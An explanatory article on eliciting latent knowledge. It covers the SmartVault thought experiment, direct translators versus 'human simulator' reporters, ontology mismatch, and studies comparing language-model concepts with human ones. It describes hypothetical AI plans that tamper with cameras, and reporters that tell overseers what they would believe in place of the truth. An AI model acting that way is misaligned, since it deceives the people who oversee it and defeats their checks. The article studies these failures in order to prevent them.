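# Human-like concepts in text-trained models and what experiments on them show about eliciting latent knowledge

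## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and where do differing concepts enter it?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem. Most experiments on ELK use language models, which learn from human writing and so may already represent the world in human concepts. The 2021 report is mainly about a harder case, a system that predicts the world well using concepts no human has. It is an open question how much we can learn about such a system from experiments on language models.

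Both kinds of system are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little, usually by gradient descent, to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. When the network handles an input, each layer computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Activations often carry information that the network was not trained to output. In the abstract of a talk, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano describes a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because this helps it predict the next frame, so the velocities are somewhere in its activations but are not labeled.

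The simplest tool for finding them is a linear probe. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the answer, record the activations h for each, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the weighted sum w·h + b is high when some property is present and low when it is absent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies two main difficulties. The method needs carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and it detects correlations, so the variables it finds may not be the ones that drive the network's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that a property can be readable from the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

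The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some process scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international expert report, efforts to improve capabilities increasingly focus on post-training.

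### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, a building that contains a diamond and a vast array of sensors and actuators. Working together, these can stop very sophisticated burglars. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well, so an AI operates them.

The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate forecast footage by how good it looks, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then picks the actions whose forecast footage the second model rates highest.

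This arrangement scores the camera footage, not the state of the diamond itself. A long and incomprehensible sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would score as well as if the diamond were safe. More cameras would help up to a point. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues against relying on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may get past any set of sensors, and partly because it is dangerous to be adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system.

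They would rather get this information from the predictor itself. If it correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its internal computation must somehow reflect the hacking, because the footage no longer depends on what is happening in the room. So they attach a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

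The reporter also has to be trained, using correct answers that people supply. They can do this for scenes they fully understand, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer these easy questions will also answer the hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible on its face, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

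### Two reporters that fit the same labels

To show how the hope could fail, the report supposes that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables connected by arrows in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. Given the values of the observed variables, the net yields probabilities for all the others. The predictor takes the footage so far and the actions as given and infers everything else, including the footage to come. Its variables may be familiar, such as whether the diamond is in the room, or obscure, such as the voltage on a wire. The people who label the training scenes have their own Bayes net, with different variables. The set of concepts and variables that a person or model uses to represent the world is called an ontology.

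The authors acknowledge that no real network is this tidy. They argue that some part of a messy predictor will probably work in a similar way, and that it would be odd for a training method to succeed on real networks but fail on such a simple one.

In this picture, the desired reporter is a *direct translator*, which computes each human variable as a function of the predictor's variables. Suppose the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and looks up which human category its coordinates fall under.

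The reporter to worry about is the *human simulator*, which takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions, contrasts it with the direct translator using two worlds with identical footage. In the first, the diamond is safe; in the second, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

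Training on the labels cannot favour the translator over the human simulator, because a person produced the labels by looking at footage and actions, and the simulator copies that process. If the labellers never make a mistake, both reporters reach the same loss, and they diverge only after training, when a strong AI starts to choose plans that people misjudge. If the labellers make any mistakes, the simulator reaches a lower loss, because it reproduces them and the translator does not.

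*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still introduces ELK through the same pair of reporters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into theorems. It replaces the human with any process that gives feedback, and calls the bad outcome an evaluation simulator. In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the training data don't determine whether the model has learned to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the two differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The general result covers any training strategy that doesn't favor one system over another when both are equally capable. If the evaluator would err in some situation outside the training set, such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator, even if the feedback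 was perfect throughout training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable system becomes an evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system share the same variables. Training could therefore produce either reporter even when there is nothing to translate. Differing concepts add a reason to expect that it will produce the wrong one. The 2021 report reaches this conclusion through three attempts to find better labels.

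### From better labels to ontology mismatch

Suppose first that a human operates the vault, tries to fool the other humans watching, and then labels the scenes. The camera software might have a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of these, while an observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer mislabels the scene. A reporter that simulates a tireless human checking all hundred vulnerabilities gets the label right, but it will still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

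One could next use AI assistants to extend what humans understand. Christiano and colleagues grant, for argument's sake, that the assistants are honest and effective, but they want a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the original predictor. Using assistants might not meet that requirement, because gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process of inquiry that people can follow. A model that explains why a protein folds as it does could easily take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold.

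One strategy is to use gradient descent to improve the human's own net, by searching through the changes a person could make to it and adopting whichever lets them predict the footage best. This closes the gap in knowledge, but in the worst case the net that predicts best has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted it could predict the footage very well but could not label anything else.

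Differing concepts enter the problem as an ontology mismatch, which is a difference between two ontologies that makes the mapping from one to the other complicated. The report uses *ontology identification* to mean the task of finding that mapping when the predictor only does inference in an unfamiliar probabilistic model. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, calls learning such a mapping the core difficulty. But a predictor might also run its own searches or train smaller models inside itself, and the report's authors could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK.

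"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that a correct mapping exists between the predictor's net and the human's net. Both nets make good predictions about the same reality, so each must correspond to it somehow, and the direct translator in effect maps the predictor's net to the world and then the world to the human's net. The report has no general definition of this correspondence, only cases in which the right answer is clear. The worry is therefore about which mapping training will select.

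The report describes three ways in which the two ontologies could differ. The predictor might use lower-level concepts than people do, such as atoms rather than solid objects. The authors often use this picture because it is easy to reason about, but they doubt that it will come up, and suspect that translation would be comparatively easy to pick out if it did. The predictor might instead use higher-level concepts that humans lack. For example, it could make long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs or desires, although one could in principle derive the individuals from those principles.

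They worry by far the most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's working parts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They can offer only rough examples, such as rules about how to think that are mixed up with beliefs about particular things, or a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. Their concrete illustration is the internals of language models, which people could only partly read. They find the optimistic view that AI systems will think in familiar terms plausible, but object that nobody knew enough to be confident of it.

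### Why the size of the mismatch matters

Labels alone do not separate the reporters, so the report's approach is to penalise some structural difference between them, starting with complexity. Training would then minimise L + λC, where L is the loss on the labelled questions, C is the number of bits needed to specify the reporter, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, L is the same for both reporters, so training favours the simpler one.

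At first, that seems to favor the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a human model of the world, a method of inference, and a way to extract the footage. The direct translator only has to specify how to compute each human concept from the predictor's state. The number of bits this takes for a given concept is its *translation length*. One can also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of a human's background knowledge.

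With a large enough advantage, the translator would score better even if some labels were wrong. If copying the labellers' errors reduces the simulator's loss by δ, the translator still scores better as long as λ(C_simulator − C_translator) is greater than δ. Christiano and colleagues make the same point informally, and it is one reason they concentrate on the case of perfect labels.

In their counterexample, C_simulator depends on the human's net and stays the same however large the predictor grows, while C_translator depends on the distance between the two nets. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of low-level physics, and the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor models solid bodies, the translation is short. If it also models the molecules beneath those bodies, then atoms, then fields, the function that identifies a person may get longer with each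 layer. Once that function is longer than a description of human reasoning, the same penalty selects the human simulator. They concede that physics has a limited number of layers, but other kinds of mismatch might also lengthen the translation.

So with the same method and labels, a complexity penalty could produce an honest reporter if the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, and a human simulator if they are not. The result depends on how the complexity of translating the predictor's concepts into human ones compares with the complexity of simulating a human, and the report doesn't estimate either for any real model.

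Penalising computation time can also fail to favour the translator. The simulator must redo a human's inference for every question, whereas the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor's net has ten trillion variables and a typical answer depends on many of them, even a quick operation on each adds up, and inference in the smaller human net may take less computation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this counterexample as weaker than the one against penalising complexity, because a clever set of questions might force the simulator to solve inference problems that really are hard.

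The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 56 of them, 24 of which were honourable mentions. ARC answered many of the proposals by assuming that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. One proposal tried to avoid a large mismatch by starting with a weak predictor, for which translation may well be the simplest way to answer. It would then strengthen the predictor in small steps and penalise only the change in the reporter at each step. ARC replied that a predictor can acquire a second way of predicting that has nothing in common with the first. Even if the new method has little weight at first, the translator immediately needs a completely new set of rules for interpreting it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The resulting reporter would probably be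 honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

### Plain questions and worst cases

Christiano and colleagues keep ELK meaningful and manageable, even if a model's concepts are alien to us, by restricting it to what they call narrow elicitation. This covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, in situations where the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. The model does not have to teach humans new concepts. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model understood the question and knew better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing and instead look for signs of it, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and, by doing so, helps the model predict well.

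Their examples show how this works across a gap in concepts. In one, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and its ontology may contain no single object that persists. It should still answer "yes" when asked whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. But if someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, "it's the same chair, nothing has happened to it" is false, whatever physics one uses. In another, an AI knows about viruses, but the people asking it questions believe that miasma causes flu. If ten guests at a party fall ill with flu, the AI should confirm that miasma was present, because something real underlies the pattern those people have in mind. It should not confirm this if a poisoner made the guests ill.

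"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says there is a good chance that such plain answers are enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are really alive and well, rather than just appearing so on camera, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

ARC restricts the problem to easy questions but sets a strict standard for solutions. Its method is a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that strategy would yield a bad reporter. The builder may argue that the situation is incoherent or that training would find the good reporter after all, but not that the situation is unlikely. The breaker may give a vague counterexample if they could make it precise on demand, and ARC's report makes one such counterexample precise using the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. ARC chose such a strict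 rule because it feared that a strategy that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

The report therefore includes extreme ontology mismatch as a move available to the breaker, not as a forecast. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, acknowledges that such situations may or may not arise in practice. The method deliberately sets aside the empirical question of whether real models have ontologies like this.

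The authors expected experiments to become important later, once some strategy had held up on paper. They began with theory partly because experiments were limited in 2021. They could try out many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. The models of the day were also too weak to show some of the problems at all, and the authors feared that the first models to make such tests easy might arrive only shortly before the first for which someone urgently needed the answer.

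## Why would training on human text make experiments on language models unrepresentative?

Within a few years of the 2021 report, language models had become strong enough for ELK experiments. They are convenient to study because they encode a great deal of knowledge and answer questions in plain English. But if they picked up human concepts from their training text, a reporter has little translating to do between their concepts and ours. Its success might then not carry over to a predictor that was trained on raw camera footage and has no concept of a diamond.

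This is the disanalogy argument. Step by step, it runs:

1. People write in terms of human concepts.
2. Predicting what they write rewards a model for representing those concepts, so text-trained models come to represent them.
3. The translation from such a model's internal state into human concepts is therefore short.
4. The hard cases of ELK are those in which the translation is long.
5. Success on text-trained models is therefore weak evidence about the hard cases.

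English has the words "diamond", "theft" and "inside" because its speakers divide the world that way, and anyone who writes "a thief took the diamond" has already classified the event as a theft. Camera footage records only patterns of light, so a model trained on it has to develop its own way of grouping them.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, and a story continues differently if a thief takes the diamond than if the diamond is safe, so a model that tracks the theft will predict the next words better. But good prediction doesn't determine how a network stores the information it uses, so a model could be fluent in a language without having its speakers' concepts. It might track the theft through thousands of separate cues about wording, none of which corresponds to theft. Its activations would then contain the information about whether the diamond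 was stolen, but the rule for reading it off them could be very long.

The fourth premise is theoretical, and Christiano and colleagues argue for it when they compare ELK with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its outputs. If a single neuron represented "the diamond is in the room", researchers could look for it by hand, or train a reporter with a penalty for reading many neurons at once. They would still have to check that the neuron they found didn't represent "a human thinks the diamond is in the room", perhaps by examining how it relates to other neurons. The problem is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the internals. It is hardest when identifying the concept takes more complexity than the predictor itself contains, in which case a reporter can more or less make up the structure that people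 are looking for.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the method being tested works only because the translation is short. A penalty on the reporter's complexity does rely on a short translation. If someone found a method that didn't rely on one, its results on language models might carry over, so we have to judge the argument separately for each method.

### What translation costs in a toy vault

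An invented example puts numbers on "short" and "long". It is purely illustrative, and none of the figures describes a real model.

Suppose a world has 100 × 100 × 100 positions, a million in all, and the vault is a box filling 1,000 of them. The predictor always represents the diamond's exact position, and the reporter has to answer only whether the diamond is in the vault. Specifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Suppose also that a human simulator takes 5,000 bits to specify, however the predictor works.

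In the easiest case, the predictor's activations contain 4,096 directions, each a weighted sum that a linear probe can read, and one of these is already high or low depending on whether the diamond is in the vault. The translator only has to identify that direction, which takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, plus one bit for whether "high" means yes or no.

Now suppose the predictor has no such direction but stores the diamond's three coordinates. The translator can describe the vault as a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. Specifying six limits with 100 possible values each takes 6 × log₂ 100, or about 40 bits. The translator must also specify which three of the 4,096 directions hold the coordinates, which takes another 36 bits but doesn't change the comparison.

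Finally, suppose that the predictor gives each position an arbitrary code, so that neighbouring positions have unrelated codes. No rule picks out the vault's codes, so the translator has to list them. Writing out 1,000 codes at about 20 bits each would take almost 20,000 bits. But their order doesn't matter, so the list needs only about 11,400 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,000 codes from a million.

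| How the predictor stores the position | What the translator must specify | Translation length | Simpler reporter, if the simulator costs 5,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ready "diamond in vault" direction | One of 4,096 directions and its sign | 13 bits | Direct translator |
| Three coordinates | The six limits of a box | About 40 bits | Direct translator |
| An arbitrary code for each position | Which 1,000 of 1,000,000 codes lie in the vault | About 11,400 bits | Human simulator |

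All three predictors represent the same fact equally well, yet a complexity penalty produces an honest reporter for two of them and a human simulator for the third. In the two easy cases, a few labelled scenes are also enough to identify one direction or roughly locate the walls of a box. With arbitrary codes, knowing 999 of the vault's codes doesn't help someone work out the last one, so the translator can't generalize from simple scenes to a position it wasn't trained on.

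How much the translation grows as the predictor becomes more detailed depends on whether the predictor stores positions in some order that the human concept can use. If the predictor divides each edge of the world into twice as many parts, it has eight times as many positions to track. Pointing to a ready-made direction still takes 13 bits and describing the box takes about 46, while the list grows to roughly 91,000 bits and the simulator stays at 5,000.

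Real networks could easily fall in between. Suppose the coordinates give the right answer everywhere except at 100 scattered positions, which the translator has to list. Describing the translator then takes about 1,500 bits, still far fewer than the simulator needs. But if no training scene involves those positions, the 40-bit box fits every training label and still gives the wrong answer at all 100 positions.

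### Whether language models think in human terms

The argument depends on text-trained models being near the top of that table. Christiano and colleagues were not sure of this in 2021. They thought the optimistic view was possible, but also that language models might do at least some of their thinking in ways that are "quite alien" and have no short explanation, and might become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability. It would then become less clear whether a model was using words to explain its own beliefs or just to predict what a person would say.

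If this darker guess is right, the third premise is false, and experiments on language models are more representative than the disanalogy argument allows.

Even if no method solves ELK in the worst case, people might solve it in practice because the worst case never comes up. The complexity of direct translators would stay within bounds if models' ontologies stayed fairly close to ours, and language models have a special reason to stay close, since they learn from language that has human abstractions built into it. On this view, the closeness that makes language models poor test subjects also makes them safer systems to build. If the most capable AI systems continue to be text-trained models, experiments on text-trained models test the kind of system that ELK methods will need to work on.

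This hope has at least two weaknesses. First, a system can communicate in a language without computing in anything like the terms its speakers use. Second, even if a model's concepts resemble human ones, the resemblance might not last as models become more capable. A predictor with unlimited computing power would do best to simulate every molecule of air in a room, so at some level of ability human abstractions stop being the best ones for prediction. That holds even if the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners form the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them, is right about weaker systems. Human-like concepts would need to persist up to the level of ability at which models become dangerous. Evidence that models' concepts grow more human-like with size would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the trend could reverse in larger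 models.

Some researchers assume that language models form concepts people lack. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* asks how people will learn about the "alien concepts" that models derive from data. In the method it describes, researchers give the model a new word for a concept present in some data and ask it to describe the word in English. They then give the model the description in place of the word and test whether it produces the same behaviour. If it does, English is adequate for expressing that concept.

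Alien concepts in a language model would not by themselves refute the third premise, because narrow elicitation only requires the model to answer questions framed in human concepts, not to explain its own. A model with ten thousand unfamiliar features and a clean "diamond in vault" direction still has a short translation for the question about the vault. The extra features lengthen that translation only slightly, since doubling the number of directions adds one bit. The premise fails only if the familiar concepts are missing, or if the model doesn't use them for the predictions we are asking about. For example, a model might use a tidy representation of "theft" to predict what people will write about thefts, but use other machinery to forecast camera footage. A reporter that read the tidy representation would then report what people believe.

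### Answers the model has already seen

As well as human-like concepts, pretraining text contains many of the answers that experimenters later try to elicit, and many examples of people answering questions honestly. Christiano raised this problem in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a 2021 post that proposes an experiment on a model like GPT-3, trained on both English and French text but few translations between them. The supervisors don't know French. They train the model on questions about grammar and word meanings, whose answers they can check in a textbook and a dictionary. They can't check its answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad, but the model must have learned something about tone because this helps it predict the next word. The experiment tests whether the training makes the model answer questions about tone honestly, and bilingual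 speakers mark the results.

His biggest concern about using language models for this was that honest answers to questions about French are very close to something in the pretraining text, while convincing bluffs are not. A model might therefore learn to be honest for a reason that wouldn't apply to questions about things no human knows. He suggested that a better subject would be a model that plays the strategy game StarCraft and has to explain it to people without having read anything about it.

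In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano thought GPT-3's pretraining was fairly likely to bias it enough towards the truth, but he was much more sceptical about other domains. One commenter expected the experiment to fail even on French, and was more pessimistic about people supervising a model's answers about the activation vectors that neural networks pass to one another. People who know no French at least have a sense of how a language works, but they have no comparable sense of how activations work.

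The fullest list of such problems is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). They wanted to know what happens when humans supervise a model that knows more than they do. Since no model was broadly superhuman, they used a small language model in place of the human and trained a much larger one on its labels, including the mistakes. The larger model usually did better than its supervisor. The researchers claimed only to have removed one of the main disanalogies in earlier work, and they described several that remained.

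One problem, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the model may have already seen answers to the tasks during pretraining. Their tasks included simple science questions, and the large model's pretraining text very probably contained similar questions with good answers. A future model might instead acquire superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning, or from data in which nobody demonstrates them. Such abilities would be latent in a stronger sense and perhaps harder to elicit, so Burns and colleagues say their results could be too optimistic. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting (asking the model directly or showing it a few examples) more than it helps further training, because prompting works best for text that the model already considers likely.

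To test whether leakage explained everything, they ran a version with images. AlexNet, an early image classifier, supplied the labels. The student was a stronger network, pretrained with a method called DINO on images alone, without classification labels. It still did significantly better than AlexNet. This is good evidence that such training can work when the model hasn't seen the answers, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts, because the student had to recover ordinary human categories.

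Burns and colleagues also worry about what they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human data, so a model trained on human labels might just imitate the humans. The large models in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small ones, and some results suggested that imitation was harder for the largest models. The good results may be partly due to this difficulty.

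In the vault example, the figure of 5,000 bits for the human simulator assumes that the reporter has to build its own model of a human. But a text-trained model may already work out what a person would say. If it has a direction for "a person would say the diamond is in the vault", the simulator takes 13 bits, the same as the best translator, and the complexity penalty doesn't favor either one. Training on human text can shorten both the translator and the simulator, so it doesn't make every ELK experiment easier. An experiment is most likely to be too easy when the translation is short and the supervisor makes mistakes that the model never learned to imitate, as when a small language model labels examples for a large one.

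The last worry on the list is that nobody knows how people will build superhuman models, and these could have new inductive biases, meaning tendencies to settle on one solution over another when both fit the training data. The translator and the simulator can fit the same labels, so a change in inductive bias could by itself change which of them training finds.

### Unfamiliar concepts and superhuman knowledge

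Discussions of whether language models are good test subjects often merge the complaint that their concepts are too close to ours with the complaint that they know too little that we don't. Christiano and colleagues separated the two by giving a counterexample for each: a predictor with no variable for "diamond", and an attack that exploits an unknown fact about transistors.

A model can know more than its supervisors without using concepts unfamiliar to them, and the reverse is also possible. In the French experiment, the model knows things its supervisors don't, but everyone involved understands what "angry" and "sad" mean. A mediocre vision system might have strange internal features and still know less about a photograph than a child.

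In 2022, language models' lack of superhuman knowledge was a serious objection to treating these experiments as representative. It was reasonable to suspect that the models had a feature for something like "what a human would say is true" and none for what the model itself believed. The two would nearly always agree on questions that people can answer, so a probe that scored well could have been reading either one. A model has little need to represent the two separately unless it knows more than people do, so future models might do so even if those of 2022 did not. This disanalogy would arise even if the model's concepts were exactly the same as ours.

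It has weakened since then. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a way of training a model only on labels it produces itself. The researchers wanted a task at which pretrained models are far better than people, and recruited five annotators as the human baseline. On the test examples, the annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80%, as high as when the researchers trained it on correct labels. Only 53.8% of the annotators' labels for the training examples were right, though the labels were perfectly consistent, and the model did worse when the researchers prompted it with them. AI systems have since surpassed their supervisors by much more, for instance by proving mathematical conjectures that people had been unable to settle. Experimenters therefore no longer need a small model, or supervisors who don't know French, to create a gap in knowledge.

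More knowledge does not make a model's concepts less familiar. The 80% result concerns a question that people understood well but answered poorly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also includes a test, designed to fail, that shows how much the method relies on the model's own concept of what a question means. In each pair of poems, the preferred one was always the one containing the word "sun", but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. Without labels, it had no way to discover this preference, because its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

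Any language model can detect whether a poem contains the word "sun", so the translation in this case is about as short as possible, but the link between the question and the right feature was missing. For ordinary questions, human text supplies that link. A model trained on millions of reviews already associates "Is this review positive?" with the feature that people have in mind. A predictor trained on other data might lack both the link and the feature, and an experiment in which a language model succeeds without labels doesn't test what happens when either is missing.

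Formal work on ELK tends to have the same gap. Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables in their theorems. They point out that ELK might be hard even to define without this assumption, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model of the world. They suggest extending the framework to agents with different subjective models.

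## How closely do the internal concepts of text-trained models match human ones?

The third premise of the disanalogy argument is true only if a short rule can compute human concepts from a text-trained model's activations. Few researchers have measured this directly. Most have measured how similar a model's concepts are to human ones overall, but a model could resemble people on average and still lack the one concept that matters.

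### Similar maps of words and objects

If a language model organises words roughly as people do, one simple rule should map its arrangement onto a human one. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) looked for such a rule in 21 language models, using 20,000 common English words. Their human reference was WikiData, a public database in which facts link entries, such as a city and its country. Existing algorithms had given each entry a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, with linked entries close together. A language model also gives each word a position in its own space.

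They used 16,000 of the words to find the rotation and rescaling that best lined up the two spaces, then applied it to the other 4,000. For the best model, a version of GPT-3, the correct entry was among the 50 nearest for more than 60% of these words, compared with 1.25% for random placement. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, and words with a single meaning were matched more accurately than words with four or more.

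A rotation in 512 dimensions, the size of one of the database spaces, has about 131,000 adjustable numbers. That is a long rule, but it covers the entire vocabulary and works on words not used to fit it, so its length per concept is small. It is also imprecise. Picking one word out of 4,000 takes about 12 bits, and narrowing the choice to 50 supplies only about 6. The conference version has a more guarded title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*.

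*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared models directly with people on a standard psychology task in which participants see three objects and pick the odd one out. The human data were 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 everyday objects. The researchers gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures. For each of the three sets of choices, they then gave every object weights on 66 dimensions, fitted to predict which object gets picked.

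Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. People and models shared dimensions for animals, food and transport, among others. In several areas, ChatGPT's dimensions were narrower than people's. For example, it had separate dimensions for fruits and vegetables. This kind of mismatch makes a translation only slightly longer, because a reporter can rebuild the broader human concept by adding a few of the model's dimensions together.

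Missing dimensions are more of a problem. People relied on "red", "white", "black" and "tubular", but neither model had a dimension for any particular colour. This may be partly because ChatGPT was given a definition of each object and not a description of the particular picture. But Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap across about 4,442 word concepts. Models trained without sensory input matched people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not on sensory and movement features. If the words "bright" and "heavy" are only loosely linked to anything in the model, a reporter can't translate them well, however simple it is.

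Du and colleagues inferred their dimensions from the models' answers because they had no access to the activations of ChatGPT or Gemini, whereas a reporter has to work from activations. In open models, similarities based on answers correlated only moderately with similarities based on distances between activations, at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. Qwen2-VL's answers matched human similarity judgements at 0.70, but its activations did so at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1 the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Qwen2-VL computes its answers from its activations, so the more human-like structure must be recoverable from them, but by a more complicated rule than measuring distances.

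*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds a closer match in the representations that models form while they infer a concept from its context. These representations converge on a shared structure that predicts human judgements and aligns with patterns of brain activity. The closeness of the match therefore depends quite a lot on where and how researchers look, which makes it hard to say in general whether models' concepts are human-like.

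### The same categories with different typical members

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models capture both the categories and these differences in typicality. They tested more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, using data from classic 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories.

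To compare the models' categories with people's, the researchers took each model's activations for the items and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort them into as many groups as people use. They scored the match between the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when groupings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. Every model beat chance, and the average at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger.

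The models matched human judgments of typicality much less closely. The test was whether items that people call typical lie closer to the category's name in the model's space, for example whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation with human ratings was below 0.15 for most models that generate text and 0.38 for BERT.

Both tests are stricter than the disanalogy argument requires. K-means finds a category only if it is among the most prominent differences between the items, whereas a linear probe can find a direction that accounts for very little of the variation. A model might also represent typicality along a direction unrelated to distance from the word "bird". A score of 0.55 therefore suggests that many category boundaries have short translations, but the low typicality figures don't show that typicality needs a long one.

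Shani and colleagues also argue that models and people organise concepts for different purposes. They score a grouping by

L = I(X;C) + β · D

where I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group, and β sets the balance. Eight items in two groups of four give I = 1 bit, while eight groups of one give 3 bits and no spread at all. A low L means a compact scheme with little spread. The models' groupings had lower scores than the human categories at every number of groups tested, which Shani and colleagues take to mean that models compress aggressively and people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

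This result is weaker than it looks, because k-means chooses groups to make D small, while the people who rated birds and furniture in the 1970s weren't trying to do that. But if the interpretation is right, it matters for translating a model's concepts into human ones, because a reporter can't recover a distinction that the model has discarded, even if people care about it.

They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 checkpoints during training. Agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then kept improving slowly while the layer where the categories were clearest moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The match with human categories thus forms early and persists through considerable reorganisation, but a reporter fitted to the old layer would need refitting.

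### Basic knowledge of space and matter

In the vault, a model needs to keep track of where things are as well as know that a diamond is a gem. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests simple concepts of this kind. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left or right, and the model has to match each turn with the side the piano is now on. Each sentence about the piano is true after only one of the turns, so a model can't succeed by preferring whichever sentence is more common.

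The test has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Among 20 open models, the best, Falcon-40B-instruct, scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people and 0.50 for guessing. In social interactions, the average model scored 0.86 and people scored 1.0. In spatial relations, the figures were 0.62 and 0.96. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's best, so the differences between domains are more informative than the size of the overall gap.

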